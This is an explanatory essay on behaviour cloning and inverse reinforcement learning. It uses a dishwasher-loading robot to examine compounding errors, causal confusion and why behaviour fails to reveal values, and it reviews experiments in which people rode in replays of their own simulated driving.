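Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, so one wrong output makes the next ones wrong too, until a second mistake happens to cancel the first. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, his formula gives about 4.7 mistakes. If plates that went in crooked always slid upright by themselves, the robot would make only about 0.1 mistakes. All of these results are possible with an error rate of one in a thousand, so the owner can learn little from that rate until she knows what happens after a slip.

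### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behaviour cloning can do much better under certain conditions. Their guarantee for a consistent demonstrator is

J(person) − J(copy) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

This formula does not contain T, and J here stands for expected reward instead of cost. R is the largest total reward a run can earn, n is the number of recordings, |Π| is the number of candidate rules that training chooses among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

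The proof relies on a person and her copy passing through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree anywhere in a run is therefore the same whether one follows her path or the robot's, so her recordings are enough to estimate it. In the dishwasher example, that chance was at most one load in ten. If the load grew to 1,000 steps and ε stayed at 0.001, most loads could contain a mistake. But longer recordings also contain more information, and Foster and colleagues prove that their bound on the chance of a mistake per load need not rise, even if the number of recordings stays the same.

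The first condition is that training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for assigning a low probability to what the person actually did. This is already common in practice. The second is that the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is, as it does if a load counts as either good or bad. If every step earns its own reward, the reward lost to errors grows in proportion to T. The third is that the same rule governs every step, as it does when a robot runs one neural network throughout.

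The conditions about the person are harder to meet. One is that the candidate rules include the rule she follows. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from recordings of people steering a simulated robot to open a drawer. The operator reaches the handle and pauses for several steps before pulling. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long the pause has lasted, so at every step it either waits or moves with some probability. No setting of its internal numbers would reproduce what the operator did. A robot without a microphone would have the same problem copying an owner who listens for the click of a plate. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that when the candidate rules leave out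 the demonstrator's own, any training that works by predicting one step at a time lets errors grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

The guarantee is also weaker when people act inconsistently. If a person sometimes takes a plate to the left of a mug and sometimes to the right, the guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving the loss takes four times as many. Noisy demonstrations are a worse problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that any method that learns only from them must, in the worst case, suffer losses that grow exponentially with the length of the task.

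In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between copy and demonstrator did not widen as the task got longer. Both demonstrators were trained programs, so the experiments don't show how often people meet the conditions. The theory implies that DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning in general when the conditions hold, although Foster and colleagues expect it to have advantages in practice.

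### Movements on a continuous scale

The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues both depend on counting each action as either the same as the person's or different. This works for chess moves and words, but a robot's joint can turn to any angle, and a copy of someone who turned it by 31.4 degrees might turn it by 31.4001. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a copy can match the person's movements arbitrarily closely and still differ from them every time. The quadratic bound then guarantees nothing, because ε is 1 and the bound allows 10,000 mistaken steps in a task of 100.

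They then prove that a small average error is not enough either. Their tasks look easy: the demonstrator is smooth and consistent, and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance die away exponentially. Even so, there are tasks of this kind in which any simple policy trained only on recordings has an error in use of at least the order of

min(1.05ᵀ · e, cap)

where e is the error on the person's own situations that n recordings make achievable. A factor of 1.05 per step comes to about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, until the error reaches the cap. A "simple" policy here is one that looks only at the current situation, changes its movements smoothly as the situation changes, and uses at most a fixed kind of randomness.

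The proof uses two physical systems and two demonstrators, each of whom keeps their own system steady but would make the other unstable. There are too few recordings to tell which system the robot is in. For example, a dish rack may run on stiff wheels or loose ones. A push that suits the stiff wheels overshoots on the loose ones, the next correction overshoots the other way, and the swings get larger. A robot that did nothing would keep both systems steady, but it would not be imitating either demonstrator. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, applying no control, or random control, eventually did better than every trained copy.

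The proof uses systems built to be difficult, and nobody has shown that a kitchen resembles them. It does not cover policies that commit to several movements at once (action chunking) or policies that use more elaborate randomness, as many current robot policies do. Recordings that spread widely enough around the person's usual path prevent errors from growing exponentially. If the system is unstable, meaning that disturbances grow unless someone corrects them, no policy or training method can remove the exponential worst case without such recordings or further interaction. For this reason, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding noise to some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the person gets back on course.

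Lazzati and colleagues offer a different explanation of why chunking helps. A policy that acts on an earlier image is using one from when it had accumulated fewer errors. For smooth systems, they prove that errors can multiply by about 2ᵀ if the policy acts on the current image, but by no more than about (k + 1)^(T/k) if it works k steps behind. For T = 100 and k = 50, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 2,601. Both are far too large to describe working robots. Lazzati and colleagues add that errors grow only quadratically, even without a delay, when a robot moves more or less directly to the positions the policy commands.

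Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, a preprint by an independent researcher, added a small error to a single movement in 12 simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and a cabinet, and tracked whether it grew or shrank over the next steps. Most cases were inconclusive. In the rest, the error grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy choose again at every step rarely turned growth into clear recovery. The tests were simulated and tracked errors for only 24 steps at most, but they suggest that we cannot assume a robot's small errors will die away.

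### Causal confusion

A copy can also go wrong without first making a slip, because training picked out the wrong cue. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two policies trained on the same recordings of a person driving. One receives the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the first policy learns to brake when the light is on. When that policy drives, nobody else is pressing the pedal, so the light stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. The second policy has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well.

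Testing on held-back recordings does not expose this fault, because the light coincides with braking in those too. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simulated tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to a policy's input. In Pong, the policy with this addition matched the held-back recordings better but played worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a driving policy in a realistic video game. When the car's recent path was added to its input, the policy predicted the recorded driving better, but it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 without the path. The collision counts varied a lot, but someone also had to intervene more often when the path was included.

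Recent robots still have this problem. *BPP* (2026) reports that giving robots a history of past images often makes them worse, because they can learn to continue their last movement instead of responding to what they see. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that chose how to pull a book from a shelf based on the white background instead of whether another book lay on top. It succeeded 44% of the time until its developers rebalanced the training recordings.

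More recordings of the same kind do not fix this. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that extra data helps only if it introduces the relevant variation. If an owner always runs the tap just before she picks up a wine glass, a hundred more evenings in her kitchen will not help distinguish the role of the tap from that of the glass. De Haan and colleagues recommend intervening instead, either by asking the person what she would do in well-chosen situations or by trying out policies that use different cues and scoring the results. For example, switching the brake light on by hand would show whether it makes the driver brake.

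### Why the owner's competence does not carry over

The argument for trusting the robot assumes that it will do what its owner would do in situations she never recorded. Much of her skill is in handling those situations, such as noticing that a plate is leaning and straightening it before she reaches for the next. She hardly uses that skill while recording a good load. Zhang and colleagues observe that the deviations most likely to compound may never occur when an expert performs normally. A very tidy owner may therefore give the robot fewer examples of recovering from errors than a clumsy one.

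Foster and colleagues describe conditions under which a copy would not fail, so these results don't show that it must. They do suggest that she could use a half-hour lesson better than by recording one perfect load after another. She could set some plates down crooked and straighten them on camera, or let the robot load while she corrects it. It would also help if the robot could recognise situations it can't handle. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies copies that abandon a task partway through when conditions have shifted. A half-loaded rack is a nuisance, but the robot has to stop before the glass falls, since neither she nor the robot can recover from that.

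## Mathematical results on why behaviour does not reveal values

Suppose the training works perfectly, so that in every situation the robot makes the movement its owner would have made. It holds on to every glass she would have held on to. It also puts the wooden chopping board in with the plates whenever she would have, and she still regrets it when the board splits. A perfect copy therefore meets reliability, the first premise of the argument for trusting the robot, but may not meet the second, value fidelity.

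An engineer might try to avoid this problem by having the robot work out her goals instead of copying her movements.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a score, called a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that this behaviour would maximise. A robot that knew its owner wanted clean, unbroken dishes could find new movements for a new kitchen, and might even become better at the job than she is. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this method and its counterpart in economics, and describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. A team working on Google Maps inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes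 by 16–24%.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the method and identified its main difficulty, which is that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives most clearly. This rule of thumb excludes the zero reward, but it doesn't prove that the person cares about the reward it selects.

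The problem matters most when circumstances change. Suppose the owner rinses her plates before loading them. A clean plate is worth 10 points to her, the effort of rinsing takes away 1 point, and her old dishwasher cleans 95% of rinsed plates but only 60% of unrinsed ones. Rinsing is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 points on average, and skipping it is worth 6. Suppose instead that she doesn't care about clean plates but enjoys rinsing, at 2.5 points a plate. She would rinse just as often, because rinsing is 2.5 points better either way. But if she buys a machine that cleans 95% of all plates, she will stop rinsing if she wants clean plates and continue if she enjoys rinsing.

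The general rule, as Rawat and Rust set it out, is that if a reward r fits the behaviour, so does

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and β is the weight the person gives to the next step compared with this one. E[ ] averages over what may follow in the place where she made the recordings, and h can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. (With β at 1, setting h to 10 for a clean plate, 6 for a plate waiting by the sink and 0 otherwise turns the wish for clean plates into the enjoyment of rinsing.) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, under the usual model of choice, behaviour in a single environment never narrows the reward down further than this.

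Observing someone in sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Cao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that such observations reveal the person's reward up to a constant, which does not affect any choice. Watching the owner at both dishwashers would show whether she likes rinsing. However, the proof assumes that she favours better actions over worse ones and departs from the best only at random.

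### Goals and ways of pursuing them

People also make mistakes that are not random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns what she wants into what she does:

p(R) = π

Here π is her own policy, or what she would do in each situation. The planner contains all her good sense, bad habits and blind spots. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, as with a perfect copy, so watching her for longer would add nothing. They then prove in one line that every possible reward is consistent with π, given a suitable planner, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

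Suppose a person eats a bag of crisps at eleven every night, and a kitchen robot has learned to bring it. She may simply want the crisps. They might give her 5 points of pleasure now and take away 4 tomorrow, when she feels sluggish. If she gives both equal weight, she gains 1 point overall, so she eats them.

Or she may lack self-control. The crisps still give her 5 points of pleasure but take away 8 tomorrow. At eleven at night she gives tomorrow only half weight, so she counts the loss as 4, again comes out 1 point ahead, and eats. At breakfast the pleasure and the loss are both in the future, so she halves both and would rather not have the crisps that evening.

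Or she may be unaware of the habit because she reaches into the cupboard while watching television. Her snacking then reveals nothing about what she wants. The robot's recordings could be identical in all three cases, but she would want the robot to bring the crisps if she enjoys them on balance, keep them out of reach if she lacks self-control, and perhaps just mention the habit if she hasn't noticed it.

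More observation does not settle whether she buys crisps because of weak self-control. If she gives her crisps away every morning and buys more every evening, weak self-control looks like the better explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite programs by Owain Evans and colleagues that use such patterns to infer a person's biases and preferences together. But this reading assumes that she sees her interests more clearly in the morning. Someone who is too strict with herself in the morning and sensible in the evening would behave the same way. Unlike the rinsing puzzle, this one remains when the observer sees her in more environments.

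Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward. They show that some absurd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits the snacker's behaviour can be. In one, she wants nothing and her planner just produces her behaviour. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does and succeeds every time. Both programs contain little more than a description of her behaviour, which any pair that fits must also contain in some form.

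Reversing both parts of a pair, what she values and how she chooses, also adds almost nothing to its length. If she likes crisps and is good at getting what she likes, it is nearly as simple to suppose that she hates them and always chooses what she hates. So we cannot use simplicity to tell even whether she likes or hates crisps. A robot with no other information has no safe option either, because whatever it does, there is some reward under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

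These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the true pair is considerably more complicated than the absurd ones. They don't prove this, but argue that human errors are irregular. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to contain thousands of such details. The argument is plausible, but the case against Occam's razor doesn't depend on it, because simplicity can't rule out the reversed pair whether or not the true pair is complicated.

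People's wishes may still be knowable despite this. We judge every day that a friend is being weak-willed or forgetful, and other people often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as sensible. A robot would need such assumptions too, and it can't get them from recordings alone.

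### Revealed and reflective preferences

Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a "revealed preference", a term that goes back to Paul Samuelson. A reflective preference is what the person would choose if they thought about it properly. Value fidelity concerns reflective preferences, but behaviour cloning has access only to revealed ones.

In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that confusing behaviour with values is a common mistake in machine learning. They imagine a smart pantry that orders groceries based on what its owner eats. She can't resist Doritos, so she has always bought a few small bags as a compromise with herself. The pantry correctly predicts that she will eat whatever is there, so it orders larger bags. Its predictions are excellent, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

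Kleinberg and colleagues compare inferring people's wants from their actions to using sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, and the crew needs physics to convert those times into distances. They argue that engineers likewise need a theory of how wants lead to actions before they can infer wants from actions. More recordings of behaviour help engineers predict behaviour but do not supply that theory.

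The main real example is an audit of Facebook. For American users, the program that ranks posts placed those by friends of another race lower. An audit in India found that it also ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. Yet in a survey, people said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's program for suggesting new friends, a choice that users make more deliberately, did not show this pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results fit the explanation that the ranking program learned from thoughtless clicks. The survey is the weak point, since people may not admit to a bias even if they hold it on reflection.

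Copying experts raises the same difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and they know of no program for automating medical judgements that takes fatigue into account. If nobody records how long each radiologist had been working, the program can learn the errors they made when tired and repeat them at any hour. A dishwashing robot could likewise copy the mistakes its owner makes when loading the dishwasher late at night.

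Still, Kleinberg and colleagues accept that automatic responses can be a better guide than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. An owner may put an awkward pan where it fits best out of habit, without being able to fully explain why it goes there. They also don't claim that anyone can measure true preferences. But people can sometimes tell that their own behaviour differs from what they prefer, as when someone would rather ride in a car that doesn't drive the way he does.

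Organisations can have the same problem when they train programs on their own records. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on résumés submitted to the company over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system did not treat men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers made the programs neutral to the particular terms they had found, but could not be sure that the programs would not discriminate in other ways. The project had ended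 by the start of 2017.

Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so it was not a perfect copy of anyone. Nothing in the résumés marked the preference for men as a mistake. Amazon's staff could call it one because they already believed that an applicant's sex should not count, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

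### Assumptions that help

The commonest assumption is that people's errors are random. In this model the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(Q/σ)

where Q is how good the action is for the person, counting its later effects, and σ is how erratic she is. If the owner puts the chopping board in the dishwasher once in a hundred loads, a robot using this model can dismiss it as a slip. If she does it every week, the robot will conclude that she wants it there.

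Rawat and Rust point out that economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. They assume that the person always chooses the best option but knows things the observer doesn't, so her choices only look random. Here, the observer wouldn't know that lateness made the owner throw everything in. The board could therefore be a slip or a sound decision made in a hurry, and the same recordings and formula fit both explanations.

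Other researchers assume more about the goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. Given that goal, the direction of each serve shows what the player believes about his chances. Similarly, a robot that assumed its owner doesn't want her things to split could infer that she was wrong about wood. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, but somebody has to supply it, along with similar ones for crystal, cast iron and so on. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is false, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while getting the person's rewards wrong.

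A robot may not need the exact reward. If it only has to choose a rack, for example, it may never need to know why its owner rinses. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a project studying which false assumptions about people do no harm. The project treats an inferred reward as close enough if it leads to the same best behaviour as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order. Rawat and Rust also cite proofs, one from 2026, that some predictions about changed circumstances hold for every reward that fits the data.

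Models of bounded rationality assume that people do the best they can with limited time, memory and attention. Forgetting about the board is then a sensible way to save attention for more important things, and the robot should not take it as a wish. This gives a principled reason to expect some errors more than others, but the modeller has to specify how much time and effort thinking takes her and which circumstances her habits suit. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a version that treats biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They object that it is extremely difficult to carry out and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as what evolution selects for.

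The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies survey a small number of users about what they want on reflection, then use the answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. They also suggest comparing more and less automatic actions, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. A robot with a single owner could ask her about the chopping board. Her answer is also behaviour, so in principle the proof about planners and rewards applies to it too. The answer is still useful if we assume that people usually mean what they say, which is reasonable for chopping boards. That assumption is weaker for larger questions, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed what people said about their values.

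A robot can also ask a person for extra demonstrations about particular features of a task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combines these with the person's first demonstrations. Earlier methods treat every demonstration as equally informative, but this method allows for the person having paid little attention to some feature the first time, and gives the extra demonstrations more weight on that feature. If the robot asked its owner to show it what to do with wooden things, for example, she would probably think about the wood. The method assumes that her goal is the same in both sets of demonstrations and that only her attention differs. The levels of attention were also set using simulated human feedback, so it is uncertain how well they describe real people.

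Corrections are useful because she is responding to something the robot is about to do. If she takes the board away as the robot lifts it towards the rack, she rejects a specific act, and an ordinary recording never shows such a rejection. This helps only if she is watching and is in a better frame of mind than when she taught the robot. The snacker might send the robot back at eleven at night for a bigger bag, then tell it at breakfast to stop buying crisps. Someone has to decide which correction counts before the robot can use either.

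## Experiments in which people rode with a copy of their own driving

The owner of a household robot may not realise that her own way of doing a task isn't what she wants until her chopping board splits. Driving researchers can find this out more easily with a design called own-style replay. They record a person driving in a simulator, bring her back as the passenger in a simulated car that repeats the recording, and ask how she liked the ride.

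Own-style replay uses no learned policy. The car repeats the participant's own movements on the same road and in the same traffic, so small errors cannot compound and the car never gets into a situation that the participant did not. If she dislikes the ride, a poor copy is not the reason. The design therefore tests value fidelity almost in isolation, because it shows whether people want to be driven the way they drive. It does not show how a learned copy would handle a road its owner never drove.

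### Fifteen students and four styles

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile track in a simulator made of a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. On a later date, the students rode as passengers on parts of the same route and experienced four driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Nobody told them that one of the styles was theirs.

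In pilot tests, people recognised their own driving by its quirks. One remembered stopping at a junction because he had pressed a tight brake too early. To disguise the driving, Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, adjusted the controls, and smoothed the car's side-to-side movements on the expressway. The smoothing did not change the distances to other cars, so the replay was nearly exact in what the experiment measured.

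The measurements included the gap to the car in front, how far from a junction the driver began to brake, and speed in turns. Basu and colleagues put these on a common scale and averaged them into a defensiveness score. Thirteen of the 15 students scored between the aggressive and the defensive car.

On average, the 15 students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .012), and nine of them preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. The p-value overstates the strength of this result because the test treats about 60 comparisons from the 15 students as independent. The effect was significant for a lane change with another car approaching fast and for a left turn at traffic lights, but not for an easier lane change or a right turn on green.

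In the easier lane change, the students on average chose a car less cautious than they had been. Several had left more room than the car that was meant to be defensive, but still preferred that car. One complained that his own recording left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably". So people don't always want a more cautious version of themselves.

The students also rated how similar each style was to their own. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs (r = .86), but the style they believed was theirs correlated only weakly with their actual style (r = .40). The two measures shared about 74% of their variation in the first case and 16% in the second. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving.

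Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive. The students may also have decided which car they liked and then assumed it was theirs. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so we cannot tell from the correlation which judgement came first. In either case, a person's impression that a car drives like her is poor evidence that it does. This is a problem for an owner who hopes to check a copy by watching it.

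### Steering on a country road

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a much more realistic simulator, with a complete car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 people who started had to stop because of motion sickness. The remaining 32 drove five kilometres of a digitised German country road with more than 30 curves and four oncoming trucks, once in clear weather and once in rain. They believed they were getting to know the route, while the researchers secretly recorded them. The car controlled its own speed, so the recordings captured only their steering.

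The participants then rode with their own replay and with three computer-controlled styles. The passive style accelerated gently and moved well away from oncoming trucks. The sportive style cut corners and took them faster. A third style, "rail", held the middle of the lane and did not react to trucks. Haselberger and colleagues took the settings from an earlier study of real drivers, basing the passive style on roughly the gentlest 15% and the sportive style on the sportiest 15%.

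After each ride the participants answered questionnaires, including one on trust. The averages over both kinds of weather were as follows.

| Style | Trust (of 5) | Grasp of the situation (of 5) | Comfort (of 10) | Predictability (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.95 | 4.19 | 8.40 | 8.44 |
| Rail | 3.89 | 3.94 | 7.92 | 7.87 |
| Own replay | 3.55 | 3.75 | 7.06 | 7.63 |
| Sportive | 3.04 | 3.25 | 5.80 | 6.64 |

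The passive style did significantly better than the replay on all four measures. People even thought the passive car assessed the road better than the car repeating their own decisions. Right after the ride, 48% classed the replay as similar to their own driving, but at the end of the study only 18% said they had clearly recognised it as their own, and 23% had noticed no similarity.

The scores for the rail style make it harder to say what people disliked about the replay. The rail style was not especially cautious, yet it scored above the replay on every measure in the table, and participants rated it significantly more reliable. Haselberger and colleagues point to earlier research in which people considered exact lane-keeping more competent. A recording of a person's driving includes small wobbles that a computer does not make, so people may have objected partly to untidy steering and not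 to the driver's style. This would not explain Basu and colleagues' result, because people had also driven the aggressive and defensive styles in that study.

The averages also don't show how much the replays differed. Everyone experienced the same passive style, but each person had a different replay, and comfort ratings varied far more for the replays (a standard deviation of 2.46 points) than for the passive style (1.41). Some participants were probably quite happy with their replay.

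### Why other studies found the opposite

Haselberger and colleagues cite four other studies in which people did prefer their own driving style (Griesche et al., 2016; Sun et al., 2020; Karlsson et al., 2021; Hajiseyedjavadi et al., 2022). They also cite two in which the preference depended on age (Scherer et al., 2015; Hartwich et al., 2015).

Age could explain some of the disagreement. Twelve of Basu and colleagues' students were between 18 and 24, and Haselberger and colleagues' participants averaged 29, so neither experiment shows much about what older drivers want.

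Simulator quality doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between these studies' results. Participants tended to prefer a style other than their own in both Basu and colleagues' stationary simulator and Haselberger and colleagues' moving one. Participants preferred their own style in Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues' study, which used a moving simulator with 24 people in Britain, and in Sun and colleagues' study, which used a stationary cabin with 36 people in China.

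The alternatives offered to participants probably matter more. In the country-road experiment, people trusted their own replay significantly more than the sportive style. If Haselberger and colleagues had offered only those two, they would have reported that people trust a car that drives as they do. A study that compares a replay with a harsh or clumsy alternative will therefore tend to favour the replay.

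The road matters as well. Basu and colleagues found that the gap between preferred and actual style changed significantly from one task to another, for the same people in the same simulator. Experiments on motorways, country roads and city streets could therefore easily produce different results even if everyone's tastes were the same. Settling the question would require a single experiment that varies age, road and alternatives.

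### Loss of control and self-image

Passengers may want a gentler ride because they have no control. Basu and colleagues cite 1999 research by Horswill and McKenna, who found that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is driving. A driver knows when she is about to brake, but a passenger finds out only when the car slows down. The passenger may want a larger gap because she cannot be sure that the car has detected the lorry ahead. The predictability ratings fit this explanation, since people found their own steering harder to anticipate than the passive car's.

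A survey offers some further support. In *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021), Jamie Craig and Mehrdad Nojoumian of Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people about their own speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking, and then about how a self-driving car should handle the same things. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, but people who already trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched them. If people want the extra caution because they don't know the driver, they should want less of it as they get used to the car. Haselberger and colleagues also expect that passengers who trust the technology more could become comfortable with more aggressive driving.

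The survey is limited because none of its 352 respondents rode in a car as part of it. They described their own driving from memory, and the students in Basu and colleagues' study were bad at recognising theirs. The two results are also somewhat at odds, since the students preferred the style they believed was their own, while most survey respondents wanted a gentler style than the one they reported. Perhaps answering the same questions first about oneself and then about the car encourages people to notice their faults and ask for better driving from the car.

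The other main explanation is self-image. People may approve of careful driving and see themselves as careful drivers, but drive less carefully than they think. Haselberger and colleagues cite research in which some drivers considered themselves non-aggressive although measurements showed otherwise.

The two explanations have different consequences for value fidelity. If loss of control is the reason, a driver may be content with how she drives but want something different as a passenger. Her recordings then contain no mistakes, but they demonstrate the wrong task. If self-image is the reason, she would not endorse her own driving once she saw it clearly, and a faithful copy would repeat what she would rather not do. Neither experiment separates these cases. Researchers could do so by showing people their measured following distances and asking both whether they would want to drive that way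 and whether they would want a car to.

It is also unclear how well a rating given just after a short ride matches what someone would want after thinking it over. The participants didn't have to be anywhere on time. Someone late for work might be glad of a car that drives as impatiently as she does, and might or might not regret it later.

Haselberger and colleagues note that some people drive more aggressively in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. If the participants did this, their replays were more aggressive than their everyday driving, and the simulator caused part of the gap between what people do and what they want. Basu and colleagues did ask their students to drive as they would on real roads, and the most common rating for how closely the simulator matched their daily driving was +1 on a scale from −3 to +3.

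These experiments had 15 and 32 participants, too few to establish how many people would reject a copy of their own driving. They still give good reason not to assume that people would want one, which matters because engineers have built that assumption into systems that learn to drive like a particular person.

### Personalised driving in 2026

In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 people who each drove the same four one-kilometre routes repeatedly in a simulator. They named the dataset Person2Drive and used it to adjust a general driving model to each person. To measure success, they described each driver's style by ten quantities and scored how closely two sets of drives matched. Scores were below 1, and a higher score meant a closer match. Repeated drives by the same person scored 0.941 on average, and drives by different people scored 0.681.

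The general model scored 0.665 for similarity to the drivers it was supposed to imitate, and the personalised versions scored 0.680. Personalisation brought most models slightly closer to their drivers. If the figures are comparable, a personalised car was about as similar to its driver as another person was. Dong and colleagues chose the ten quantities because drivers differed most on them, but passengers may not care about them.

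In a further test with 50 participants, 76% preferred the personalised version to the general model on one route and 72% on another. Dong and colleagues do not state what question the participants answered, so it is unclear whether the result shows what people want. They present it as a sign that their similarity score agrees with how people perceive driving style. Personalisation had also raised the model's general driving score from 58 to 70 on their own routes, so people may have preferred the new version because it drove better, regardless of whose driving it resembled.

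In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine a person's habits with spoken-style requests such as "I'm late for work". They recorded 30 drivers in 20 simulated situations and trained a model to link each driver's questionnaire answers to their driving. The model can produce a style from the questionnaire alone, so it can attempt to imitate someone whose driving it was not trained on. Ten evaluators compared the model's driving with recordings of the real drivers and rated the resemblance from 1 to 10. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8.3 for two drivers in the training data, and 7.8 and 8.0 for two who were not.

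Those ratings measure resemblance only. A request, on the other hand, lets a passenger ask for something other than her habits. To respond to requests, Wang and colleagues train the model with a reward of the form

R = w₁ · safety + w₂ · efficiency + w₃ · comfort

where the three weights depend on the request and the traffic situation. A language model proposes the weights and experts review them. "I'm late for work" raises the weight on efficiency, for example. This is a reasonable guess about what the passenger means, but it is an assumption about her values that she did not supply. In a separate test, five evaluators watched short clips of the car responding to different requests and judged how well it had followed each one, how comfortable and efficient the drive was, and how safe it seemed. They were watching someone else's ride, so their scores are weak evidence about what a passenger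 would choose for herself.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, assume that people expect an automated car to drive much as they do themselves, but their system has a slider for aggressiveness, so a person who tailgates can set it lower than her own driving would suggest. The scale comes from rules that Liu and colleagues wrote to compare pairs of driving actions. Higher speed and more throttle count as more aggressive, and when another car is within 20 metres, so do closeness to it and departure from the lane. Such a slider only lets passengers express preferences that vary along the scale the engineers chose, so someone who likes brisk acceleration and long following distances would have trouble expressing that with one number.

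The clearest attempt to measure what people want comes from the carmaker Porsche. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) object that researchers usually judge personalised driving by how well it copies someone's manual driving, without asking whether the person is more satisfied. Their system starts from a cruise control that sets its speed from map data and the legal limits, and learns from the moments when the driver presses a pedal or changes the set speed because she dislikes what the car is doing.

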